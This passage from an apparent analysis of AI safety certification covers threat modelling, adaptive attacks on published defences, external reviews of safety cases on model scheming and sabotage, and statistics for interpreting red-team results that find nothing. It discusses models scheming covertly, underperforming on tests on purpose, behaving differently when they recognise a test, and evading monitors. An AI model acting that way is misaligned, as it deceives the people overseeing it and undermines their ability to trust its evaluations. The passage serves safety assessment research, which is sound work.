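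These results weaken any comparison that relies on a single reviewer, including the one on the nine websites. They also mean a certifier can't judge a reviewer from a CV and would learn more by giving the reviewer a design with planted faults.

### Reviewing a design for threats

So far this section has covered reading code, but a certifier's experts usually read a design. The best-known procedure for finding security problems in a design is threat modelling, in which an analyst works out what an attacker might do to each part of the system before anyone builds it.

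Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, studied a method called STRIDE, which Microsoft uses on all its products. The analyst first draws a diagram showing where data enters the system, how it moves and where it stays. He also lists the security assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen in on a network. The name STRIDE comes from six kinds of threat:

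- spoofing, or pretending to be another user or program
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying that one did something
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining access that one shouldn't have

A fixed table shows which of the six kinds of threat apply to each type of element in the diagram. For example, an outside user can be an impostor or deny having sent an order, while a running program is open to all six. For each match, the analyst goes through a checklist of known ways to carry out that threat, discards those the assumptions rule out, and writes up the rest.

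The participants were 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online, working from about 50 pages of documents. In the third year, another 16 analysed a similar system that already had some security controls, to see whether the results still held. Scandariato and colleagues concluded that the method was not hard to learn but took a lot of time, and that the teams overlooked many threats.

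This suggests that following a systematic procedure is not enough to make a design review complete. The students missed a lot even though STRIDE guides the analyst through every element and every kind of threat. Professionals who know their own system might do better, but busy experts reading a design without a structured procedure could do worse.

The list of assumptions is another weak point. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system, or nearly seven per model. Analysts used them for many purposes, but mostly to exclude threats from further analysis. For example, an analyst who assumes that nobody outside the company can reach a server won't consider outside attacks on it.

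A red team can check the assumption that nobody can reach the server by trying to reach it. This is one of the clearest ways for an attack to add something to a design review, but it works only if the rules of the exercise allow it. If the certifier forbids the red team from touching the server because it is supposed to be unreachable, neither the review nor the attack will test that assumption.

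Reviewers can also think more like attackers. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared two ways of analysing threats in industry, one that considers risk from the beginning and one that leaves it until the end. People who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats, worked out detailed attack scenarios and discussed whether each was feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The two groups did not differ in the rate at which they found high-priority threats, so the better result may owe as much to extra time as to the method. Still, a certifier who worries mainly about severe failures should prefer reviewers who keep working on those over reviewers who finish early with a long list of less serious ones.

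### Designers who attack their own designs

The strongest evidence for attacking a finished design comes from image classifiers, which label what a picture shows. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and researchers have published many defences against this. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works.

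In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen defences published at leading machine learning conferences. The designers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also got past twelve defences for language models.

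Each of the thirteen designs had therefore passed expert review and its designers' own testing despite having a fatal weakness. Even honest, skilled designers are badly placed to test their own work. If they did not think of a weakness while building a defence, they will probably not think of it while testing the defence. They also have less reason to keep going after their first few attacks fail.

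Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different lessons, not at random, so the fact that all thirteen failed can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail. The result is also not a fair test of design review at its best, because conference reviewers usually spend a few hours judging whether a paper is worth publishing, and nobody relies on them to certify a system.

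The outsiders read the papers and thought about where each defence might fail before they ran anything. The case is therefore good evidence for giving a design to independent people who want to break it, but weaker evidence that running attacks is better than reading the design.

### Security faults that only readers found

It would be wrong to conclude that attacking a system always teaches more than reading it. On the nine websites, the reader found 52 vulnerabilities that the scanner missed. Sixteen of these affected a whole website:

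| Weakness | Websites affected | Found by the reader | Found by the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forged requests | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Insecure handling of logins | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Insecure password storage | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The reader was also clearly better at finding ways around access checks. These checks depend on a policy about who may do what, and a scanner without that policy can't detect that the wrong person has seen a page. The scanner was better at finding some simpler flaws, where the website's immediate response reveals the problem.

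Some of these gaps are just limits of one scanner. For example, one of the scanners used on OpenMRS flagged missing protection against forged requests, in which another website gets a logged-in user's browser to do something the user never intended. A person attacking the site could also notice that this protection is missing.

Some of the websites stored passwords as plain text, so anyone who stole the database could read them. Such a site accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one, as a secure site does, so testing from the login page cannot reveal the difference, but someone reading the code can quickly see it.

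The static tools run on OpenMRS also found severe faults that the testers missed. They found 39 places where the program might leave a database connection or similar resource open after an error, and 10 of the 11 severe failures to protect the integrity of software and data. An open connection may do no visible harm until hundreds have piled up, and a tester with three hours is unlikely to see that. However, the tools flagged patterns in the code, and nobody built an exploit for each one, so some may be of no use to an attacker.

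Plain-text passwords do harm only after an attacker has got into the database. Similarly, in any system with several layers of protection, a red team that never gets past the outer layer learns nothing about the inner one, even if the inner one doesn't work at all. To check the inner layer, the certifier can have someone read its design, or give the red team a copy of the system with the outer layer switched off.

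## How reliable is the review of a written safety argument?

A certifier's experts often review a safety case as well as a design. The design describes what the builders made, and the safety case gives their reasons for believing it is safe enough. Reviewers of recent AI safety arguments have found serious weaknesses just by reading and asking questions, but nobody knows what share of the total they found.

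### How a safety case is built

A safety case makes a main claim about a system in a particular use. Its writers split that claim into smaller ones, argue that the smaller claims together establish the main claim, and support each of the smallest claims with evidence.

Suppose a company claims that somebody will always stop its coding assistant from sending customer data outside the company. It argues that a monitor flags every attempt, and that a program holds each flagged attempt until a staff member has judged it. Its evidence is a test in which the monitor flagged all 200 attempts, and a duty roster for the staff.

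A reviewer could raise three defeaters. The roster may cover only weekdays. All 200 attempts may have used email, although the assistant can also upload files. Even if the monitor flags everything and somebody judges every attempt, a tired employee may approve one by mistake. Both smaller claims would then be true and the main claim still false, so the argument itself is faulty.

People often write a defeater as a sentence starting with "unless". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, unless it meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

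### What a reviewer checks

A reviewer usually begins with the scope of the claim: which system it covers, who will use it and for what, what counts as harm, and how long the claim is supposed to hold. If the coding assistant gets a new tool next month, the argument above may no longer apply.

The reviewer checks the logic by assuming that all the smaller claims are true and asking whether the main claim could still be false. She checks the evidence by asking whether it would have looked different if the claim it supports were false. For example, a test that used only email doesn't show that the monitor checks uploads, because the result would have been the same if the monitor ignored them.

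Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page points to them. The reviewer has to work out for herself how the system might cause harm, then check which of those ways the argument covers. She can do this at a desk, but she can't check from there whether the roster matches who actually turns up.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company's researchers argued that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

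In one branch of the argument, the researchers claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). In the other, they claimed on the basis of tests that the model lacked at least one of these abilities. If both are necessary, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. But if a model could cause severe harm with much less stealth, lacking that level of stealth doesn't make it safe, and the argument depends entirely on its lack of situational awareness.

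*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by an external team of six. Each member spent about a day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

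The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for writing and examining safety cases. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield took part in the review, so the results show what the method can do with one of its developers on the team.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then examined the scope, built its own model of the system and worked out how the system could cause severe harm. Two members checked every step of the argument, one branch each, and then criticised each other's work. Others checked the cited literature and weighed the test results. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

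### What the reviewers found

Much of the reviewers' trouble came from the case's unclear scope. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it only as research. The company had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above a billion dollars, more than a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

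The reviewers also checked whether the evidence matched its labels. The diagram of the argument listed "threat modelling and examples" in support of the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In the text, the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company. They called this an intuitive analogy.

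They then looked for counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated two billion dollars or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let through a single bad change, and no stealth was required.

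The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, so only the CrowdStrike failure was severe by their definition. But one example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The original argument still fails even though both events were accidents, because a change that does so much damage by accident could do the same if somebody intended it.

Barrett and colleagues assessed the test results by asking how much more likely they would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weak support to the wider claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. The tests might not capture the right abilities, and a model might do better with the tools and accumulated information it would have in practice.

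The reviewers decided not to publish numbers for this because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the test results overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found it a useful discipline but did not find its outputs directly useful.

The table sorts some of the main concerns by whether running the system could help to settle them.

| Concern | Could running the system help? |
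|---|---|
| The case has no definition of severe harm | No |
| "Internal deployment" could mean one laboratory or all of Google | No |
| The case has no measurable conditions for when it stops being valid | No |
| Ordinary oversight may not prevent severe harm | Yes, if a red team attacks the oversight |
| The tests may not reflect what the model can do in real use | Yes, with more realistic tests |
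| The model may have done badly on the tests on purpose | Possibly, with further tests |

No red team could have resolved the concerns in the top three rows. A red team would have needed answers to the top two before starting, because it has to know which system to attack and what counts as success.

### What the structured method added

At the end of the three-month project, the team went back to the doubts that members had written down after their first reading. When pooled, these lists already contained many of the points that the later analysis developed. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more of them. The members had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so they already had some training when they did the first reading.

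The structured analysis also never followed up on a few significant doubts from the first reading. One was that the safety case treated a model as either having or lacking each ability, when it may have an ability in part. Barrett and colleagues add that if they had been in closer contact with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

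A certifier could therefore learn a good deal by having several experienced people read the safety case separately for a few days. She should keep each reviewer's list of flaws because, as in capture-recapture studies, little overlap between similar reviewers' lists would suggest that they missed a lot.

The full review took four person-months, or about 600 hours, compared with 90 to 100 hours for one of Fagan's inspections. Four people would have to work full time to finish that much work in the thirty days that Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers.

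The reviewers spent none of those hours running anything. They did not repeat Google DeepMind's tests, although the company had made them public. No one has measured what the reviewers missed, and as with Fagan's error counts, the length of their list doesn't show it.

The reviewers had also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they judged the argument by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field, not a problem specific to Google DeepMind. If so, equally demanding reviewers would find similar gaps in most AI safety cases, and finding them in one case is weak evidence that the system it covers is more dangerous than others. Reviewers would need to be given both good and bad arguments to test how well such a review tells them apart.

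### Reviews with access to the developer

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk arguments with much better access. The earliest was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible.

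For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reviewers saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of test data. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions their assessment depended on. One was that training had not pressured the model to make its written reasoning look better than it was. Monitors read that reasoning, so such pressure could make them less reliable.

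Anthropic at first answered that the amount of this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider could not have found the mistake by reading the report, because Anthropic itself was wrong about what had happened in its training.

METR's review of Anthropic's safety argument took about ten weeks and went through several drafts. An earlier draft listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, some of them new. The numbers fell partly because Anthropic made corrections, so the review improved the argument as well as judging it. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident in some of its tests, because a model might recognise a test and behave differently.

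Even with this access, METR had to take some things on trust. Its reviewers couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models. To check for misrepresentation, they asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but they had completed only one interview by publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

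### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's next sabotage report, in February 2026, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and was again unsure whether the model had recognised the tests. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees.

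Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 respondents believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, although three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five. METR wrote that all five then changed their answers, and worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

Two months later, METR discussed the same survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examines a different argument, about the risk that AI systems could automate research. METR had since learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the review corrects a count that METR's reviewers had repeated in March. Those reviewers were careful, had unusual access and had criticised the survey, but they still repeated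 a false statement about its result because the mistake was in the underlying answers and not in the text.

Once the reviewers had read the questions, they could see other problems with the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50 percent", so an employee who thought the risk was 1 percent and one who thought 45 percent would have given the same answer. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling a level of risk in or out, and the questions in the key table were about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not check for itself how much pressure they involved.

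METR (2026) agreed with this risk report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. The reviewers relied instead on their own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report that it had automated a field of research in the months since its release. In March, too, they wrote that they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A certifier who has to decide before release has no evidence from public use, so she would have been left with an argument the reviewers thought was too weak.

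METR also recommended that Anthropic red-team several of its review processes. In a separate three-week exercise, a METR researcher red-teamed some of the monitoring and security systems described in the sabotage report and found new vulnerabilities, though none that severely undermined the report's main claims.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. It did not, and the only change it required was vaguer wording for one minor issue. It also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. But a certifier should find out whether a developer has such a veto before treating a published review as independent. She also can't assume that an outside review will happen. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026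 report had not done so.

### A safety case that passed review

Industries that have used safety cases for longer have seen what can happen when a bad one is accepted. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all fourteen people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), from an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct and ignited.

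The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft about two years earlier. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported it, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. He thought a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

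Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. People treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

The open hazards were in the documents, and the people who should have checked the work had not done so properly, so the Nimrod case doesn't show that a diligent reader would have missed the danger. It is better evidence that an approval means little when nobody knows what the reviewers did. It also counts against relying too much on running a system, because thirty years of flying had made people more confident in an aircraft with a fatal fault.

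Flawed safety arguments also occur where there has been no disaster. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety arguments, from air traffic management and nuclear waste disposal, and found fallacies in them. Their catalogue of common mistakes includes circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. A fallacy leaves the certifier with less reason to believe the argument's conclusion than she thought she had, although the conclusion may still be true, as METR's verdict on the staff survey shows.

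### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will collect reasons to think it is. She recommends that engineers instead try to show that it is unsafe. A reviewer who reads the finished case may develop the same bias, because it presents the reasons for confidence in the order its authors found most convincing.

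Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the method itself should include a search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. In Assurance 2.0, people look for defeaters for each claim, step and piece of evidence, and record them. They then either answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The writers also have to state why each step of the argument is valid, so reviewers have something specific to challenge.

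This is a reasonable answer to Leveson, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case both used the method and took her advice. To guard against bias among reviewers, they also worked alone before discussing anything, and they recommend that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before seeing the developer's opinion.

But there is little evidence on how many defeaters such a search finds. In the experiments on threat modelling, students who followed a systematic procedure still overlooked many threats, and a team that checks every step of an argument may also miss what the argument leaves out. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 publications and describe current practice as largely ad hoc, with poor records of how people found defeaters and why they dismissed them. They warn that developers could exploit these weaknesses to project false confidence. For example, a developer could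 list and answer thirty easy defeaters but omit one that would seriously undermine the argument.

A certifier can guard against this by asking who raised each defeater and what convinced them it was resolved. If the developer's own staff raised and answered every defeater, the certifier has learned little about what a hostile reader would find.

### Putting numbers on confidence

A certifier would benefit if reviewers could express their confidence in a whole safety case as a probability. Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate one from judgements about the parts. In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) found that supporters of these techniques usually offered an example with a plausible result rather than an experiment. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also give implausible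 results, and recommended further validation before using them to approve a critical system.

A safety case can be hard to assess as a whole even when reviewers have estimated the probability of each claim. Suppose it depends on ten claims that must all be true, and reviewers give each a probability of 95 percent. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If they all depend on the same test and are either all true or all false, it is 95 percent. If no two of them can be false at once, it is 50 percent. The reviewers' estimates are consistent with any probability from 50 to 95 percent, and they don't account for hazards that nobody thought of.

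### How often experts agree

If two qualified reviewers would reach opposite verdicts on the same document, a certifier can't put much weight on either. No one seems to have measured how well reviewers of AI safety cases agree, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement on a related task, in which ten AI safety researchers judged short research proposals written by a model.

Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preferences with those of the two in the other pair. Guessing would produce agreement half the time.

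The researchers agreed 53 percent of the time before discussion, which is hardly better than guessing. Agreement was 49 percent afterwards, so discussion did not help overall. Among the preferences they still held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68 percent, but these made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons (about 18 percent).

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77 percent of the time. These are the clearest cases, so the estimate does not measure the accuracy of experts in general.

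Judging which of two research ideas is better is more a matter of taste than finding a flaw in a safety argument. Reviewers would presumably agree more often about whether a roster covers weekends than about whether a line of research is promising. But some questions in a safety case are closer to judging research ideas, such as whether a set of tests captures the ability that matters. For these questions, a certifier should ask several reviewers separately, record how confident each one is, and give little weight to opinions held with low confidence.

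AI models did worse than the experts on the same pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the recorded preference 60 percent of the time, but only 48 percent when it was set to reason less before answering. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. With only 92 pairs, a model whose true match rate was 60 percent could easily score anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

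A model's strictness as a reviewer can also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models with experts who judged the soundness of research proposals from the text alone. With a standard prompt, an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, recognised every proposal that the experts thought sound but only 5.4 percent of those they thought unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. A certifier who uses a model as a reviewer should therefore test the exact prompt on both sound and flawed arguments.

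## What does a red-team exercise that finds nothing prove?

A red team may find nothing, whereas reviewers of a safety case usually raise objections. How much more a certifier should trust the system after such a result depends mainly on how likely the team was to succeed if the system had a serious fault.

### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations in which nobody died. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication that has not happened yet may still happen. If none of n patients has had it and n is above 30, its probability is at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

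The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

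*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or one in 174, at 95 percent confidence. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of giving no harmful answers. It doesn't mean that this model has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit, because that also depends on how likely a higher failure rate was before the test.

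A limit of 0.57 percent gives little assurance against an attacker. At that failure rate, someone who makes 520 more attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the upper limit as a best estimate can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose an old monitor misses 0.4 percent of forbidden actions, and its replacement has caught all 520 forbidden actions in a test. A certifier who compares the old monitor's 0.4 percent with the replacement's upper limit of 0.57 percent would keep the old monitor. But if the replacement were no better than the old one, it would have had only a 12 percent chance of catching all 520, so the replacement is probably better.

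### Failures too rare to test for

A tester needs about three million clean trials to show that failures are rarer than one in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for aircraft control software with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so engineers would expect to wait 1.1 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years with ten thousand copies running at once.

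Another approach is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by considering an assessor with no prior opinion. After t hours without a failure, that assessor should put the probability of another s failure-free hours at t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 percent. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for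 only 1,000, must have been almost that confident before the test began.

A good track record provides only a little of that belief. If a method of building systems has met its target all n times it was used, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior opinion. A team whose last eight protocols were all sound therefore has a 90 percent chance that its ninth will be sound.

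Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought their basic message was right, but noted that faster computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then becomes whether the test setup and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

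Unnoticed failures can weaken the evidence from even a long test. Basili and Selby's testers reported only about 70 percent of the failures in their output. If a red team likewise misses about 30 percent of its successful attacks, at random, 520 apparently clean trials limit the true failure rate to 0.82 percent instead of 0.57 percent. If its records can't show a certain kind of failure, no number of clean trials can limit the rate of that kind.

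Adding a second layer of protection doesn't remove the need for testing either. If two monitors each miss one forbidden action in a thousand and their misses are independent, both miss the same action only once in a million. But 10,000 attempts without a double miss show only that double misses are rarer than about one in 3,300. Butler and Finelli likewise argue that it takes as much testing to confirm that backup programs almost never fail together as to confirm that the whole system almost never fails.

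### When a null result is good evidence

The rule of three uses only the number of trials, so it gives the same result whether the attacks were skilled or careless. Kaur accounts for skill by comparing the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe system with the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. A campaign is one complete effort to defeat the system, however many attempts it includes.

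If these probabilities are q₁ and q₀, the likelihood ratio of a null result is

(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀).

The likelihood ratio for a red-team exercise that finds nothing is the probability of that result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the odds that the system was unsafe before the exercise by this ratio gives the odds afterward.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a null result has a 10 percent chance if the system is unsafe and a 90 percent chance if it is safe, so it divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A certifier who started at 50 percent should now put the chance that it is unsafe at 10 percent. Kaur measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds, so this result provides 3.17 bits.

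With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, the ratio is 0.10/0.15, or 2/3. Five independent campaigns that all find nothing give a ratio of (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13, which is 2.92 bits of evidence. Together they provide less evidence than the single campaign above, even though the team is just as good at defeating unsafe systems.

A red team might succeed against 85 percent of safe systems because it counts every small breach, such as a monitor logging an event a few seconds late, as a success. Almost any system would fail such an exercise. A red team can also be uninformative because it rarely succeeds against any system, as in the last row of the table.

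| Success against unsafe systems | Success against safe systems | Campaigns that find nothing | Odds of being unsafe divided by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 20% | 2% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.29 |

A clean run on a fixed list of prompts can be just as weak as evidence. Suppose the certifier wants to know whether a model fails once in a thousand prompts or once in two thousand. A clean run on 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by only 1.3, which is 0.38 bits of evidence. Matching the 3.17 bits from one good campaign would take about 4,400 prompts. The same clean run is much stronger evidence when failures are more common, dividing the odds of the higher rate by 14 if the choice is between 1 percent and 0.5 percent.

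The next table shows how quickly the required number of prompts grows as failures become rarer.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Clean prompts needed for the model to have under a 5% chance of passing | Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by ten, against a model that fails half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
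| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so none has enough for the lower three rows.

### Checking the formula and its inputs

Kaur, the paper's only author, works at a security company's research laboratory, so it makes sense to check the formula against older statistics. If the safe system never fails, q₀ is zero and the ratio for n trials becomes (1 − q₁)ⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 gives the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini weight each possible failure rate λ by e^(−λt) after t hours without a failure. When failures are rare, the ratio of the weights for two rates is almost the same as the ratio from Kaur's formula. The mathematics is sound, and Kaur doesn't present it as new.

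Kaur is wrong, though, to write that the evidence from the 90/10 and 90/85 procedures differs by two orders of magnitude. By the paper's own formula, one campaign gives 3.17 bits under the first procedure and 0.58 bits under the second, which differ by a factor of about five.

The probabilities are also only illustrations, and a certifier needs real ones. She can estimate q₁ with positive controls, and q₀ with copies of the system that she has good reason to think are sound. Suppose the red team defeats all ten faulty copies and none of the ten sound ones. Taken at face value, these results make q₁ 1 and q₀ 0, so a single null result would prove the system safe, which is absurd.

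The pessimistic limits are more sensible to use. For ten copies of each kind, they are 74 percent for q₁, as worked out earlier, and 26 percent for q₀. A null result then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by only 2.9, so a certifier who started at 50 percent should still think there is a 26 percent chance that it is unsafe. With perfect results on thirty copies of each kind, a null result would divide the odds by about 9.5. Using both limits at once is cautious, but the calculation shows that a flawless record on a few copies justifies much less confidence in a null result than it seems to.

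Developers rarely publish enough data for even the simpler calculations. In nine documents describing developers' safety tests, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### Why a campaign counts as one trial

If one expert makes a hundred attempts to break a protocol, choosing each in light of the last, they count as one independent trial. All of them depend on the same knowledge, early guesses about where the system is weak, and blind spots. If the expert never thinks of the component with the fault, all hundred will fail for that reason. A second independent trial requires someone else to start again without seeing the first expert's notes.

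This greatly changes the result of the rule of three. Counting the attempts as a hundred trials gives an upper limit of about 3 percent on the chance that an attempt succeeds. Counting the whole campaign as one trial gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the chance that another campaign succeeds. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n doesn't work for small n.) Five campaigns that find nothing lower the limit to 45 percent, and ten lower it to 26 percent. Few certifiers could afford enough campaigns to reach a reassuring limit this way, so they need to know how good the red team is.

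A team that learns from each failure over a hundred attempts should be much more likely to succeed than one that sends a hundred prompts from a list, and that skill raises q₁. Also counting the attempts as separate trials would count the same work twice.

Common practice encourages this mistake. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) describe the standard measure, attack success rate, as the share of all attempts that succeed, and add that it depends on the session and may not be reproducible. Even if the rate against one system is reproducible, the certifier can't infer from it how often the same team would succeed against a safe system.

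### How dependence weakens a long test

Even without an adaptive attacker, trials can depend on each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which failures can come in clusters. The system fails on a share x of all trials, and after a failure it fails again on the next trial with probability λ. The chance of n trials without a failure is then

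(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is 1, the system either passes every trial or fails every trial, so n clean trials provide no more evidence than one. The table applies the formula to a system that fails on 1 percent of trials.

| Chance that another failure follows a failure | Chance of 520 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent trials) | 0.5% |
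| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 100% | 99% |

A certifier who wrongly assumed independence would think such a system had almost no chance of passing. Salako and Zhao warn that assessments relying on this assumption can be "extremely optimistic". They recommend that assessors state how much they doubt the assumption and calculate the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt.

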